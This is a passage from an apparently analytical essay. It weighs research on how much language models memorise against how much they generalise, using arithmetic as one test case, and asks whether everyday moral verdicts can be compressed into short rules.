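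### When a model runs out of room

If a model could store every example it read, it might not need to find short rules. Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens, where every bit saved counts as memorisation. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

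At that rate, the whole table of three-digit sums would fit into about 2.4 million parameters, so a model of Chinchilla's size would never have to learn to add just to save space.

The team found that models trained on real text did worse on new text as the training set approached their capacity, and better once it exceeded that capacity. One explanation the team offers is that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns. With enough training text, the models completed passages from the training set no more often than unseen passages, so the team attributes the successful completions to generalisation.

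A rough calculation shows that this can't be the whole explanation for large models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Gopher could store about 1.0 trillion bits. Its 300 billion training tokens are roughly 1.2 trillion bytes of text, which compress to 0.8 trillion bits at a typical 0.7 bits per byte. By this estimate, Gopher could have stored all its training text, yet it predicted new text well and scored 60% on MMLU. Chinchilla was trained on about 16 times as much as it could store. The figure of 3.6 bits comes from far smaller models, so both estimates could be well off. A more important difference is that Gopher was trained on most of its text only once, while training on random tokens repeated each sequence at least 250 times.

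Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, propose that whether a model memorises before it generalises depends on how fast it does each. They trained small models on division in clock arithmetic, using half of all possible pairs of numbers, and measured how many passes through the data each model needed before it could solve the other half. They also measured how long each model took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Many models with room to memorise all the training answers generalised immediately. Memorisation consistently came first only in larger models, which memorised faster.

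The time needed to memorise depended on the fraction f of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

passes needed ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

A model with twice the capacity needed to store the data takes about 3,100 passes to memorise it. A model with five times that capacity takes about 37. Generalisation also got faster with size, but less steeply, so in large enough models memorisation came first. Those models could still learn the rule afterwards.

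This complicates Morris and colleagues' account, in which models begin to generalise when their memory is full. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because modular division has one short rule that covers every pair of numbers, whereas web text has no such rule. Song and Ye also measured only 0.785 bits per parameter, so the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured is not universal. Song and Ye's crossing point predicted only roughly where delayed generalisation would begin.

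Few sums recur often enough in ordinary training text to be memorised, which should favour learning the rules of arithmetic over memorising answers. But the model also sees few sums from which to learn those rules. Neither study mixed a rare rule into a large body of other text, which is the situation that matters for Chinchilla.

### Everyday moral verdicts and their exceptions

The moral version of the hypothesis is that no short rule captures everyday moral verdicts because they depend on so many exceptions. Reading someone's diary is wrong, but perhaps not if she asked you to, if she died a century ago, or if she is missing and it might show where she went. Jonathan Dancy and other moral particularists make the related claim that a feature that counts against an action in one case may count in its favour in another. Their claim is about ethics, and it doesn't settle how long a description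 of people's verdicts would have to be.

Whether exceptions prevent compression depends on how they combine. Suppose 20 yes-or-no circumstances bear on a case. If each counts for or against the action by a fixed amount, 20 numbers describe every verdict. If every combination has its own unrelated verdict, describing them all takes a table of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million bits. A language model could store that table in fewer than 300,000 parameters, but it would have to be trained on every combination, because learning some verdicts would not help it predict the others.

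People can judge new cases, and they largely agree, so everyday verdicts can't be as irregular as that table. Raters in India agreed with 93.9% of the labels in the collection from which Moral Scenarios was drawn. If the chance of disagreement were the same for every case, an ideal predictor would need about 0.33 bits per verdict, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Verdicts on clear everyday cases are therefore mostly predictable, however long the rule that produces them. The Moral Machine results suggest that verdicts on one narrow kind of dilemma have a fairly short description, since nine effects capture much of the average respondent's preferences.

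PhilPapers is the closest thing to moral text in The Pile. Chinchilla's 0.656 bits per byte on it is in the middle of the model's 19 results, and the improvement over Gopher was slightly larger than for scientific papers. So philosophical writing is not unusually hard to compress. But PhilPapers covers much besides ethics, and how well academic prose compresses is poor evidence of how well judgements about diaries would.

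Even for a collection of everyday moral stories, the average bits per byte would be hard to interpret. A yes-or-no verdict at the end of a 100-character story contributes at most 0.01 bits per byte, so a model could go from guessing to getting every verdict right with almost no change in the average.

A more direct test would count only the bits needed to encode the verdicts. Researchers could give a model labelled cases one at a time, recording how many bits each verdict takes before training the model on that case. Finzi and colleagues plot a curve of this kind and use the area between it and its final level as a rough estimate of how much structure a model has learned. If the verdicts follow a short rule, the bits per verdict should drop quickly and stay low, whereas if there are many exceptions, they should fall slowly and keep falling as new kinds of case appear. The same test could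 be run on sums for comparison, though the model would have to start without much knowledge of either subject.

### Which version survives

The rule for arithmetic has a short description. Generated arithmetic problems do contain much that nobody can predict, but this doesn't explain low scores, because in an exam the model is given the question and graded only on its answer.

The remaining claim is about training and computing time. A short rule may save so few bits in each batch that a model learns it slowly from predicting text, and the model may be unable to apply the rule in the computation for a single token. Chain of thought is consistent with the second possibility, since it raises mathematics scores without changing the model's parameters or training text. Finzi and colleagues' definition allows for this, because giving the program more running time can reduce the total length and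 never increases it.

The conjecture that moral verdicts lack a short rule remains reasonable. It isn't needed to explain the low scores on Moral Scenarios, because the answer format accounts for much of the difficulty. Bits per byte on philosophy papers can't confirm or refute it.
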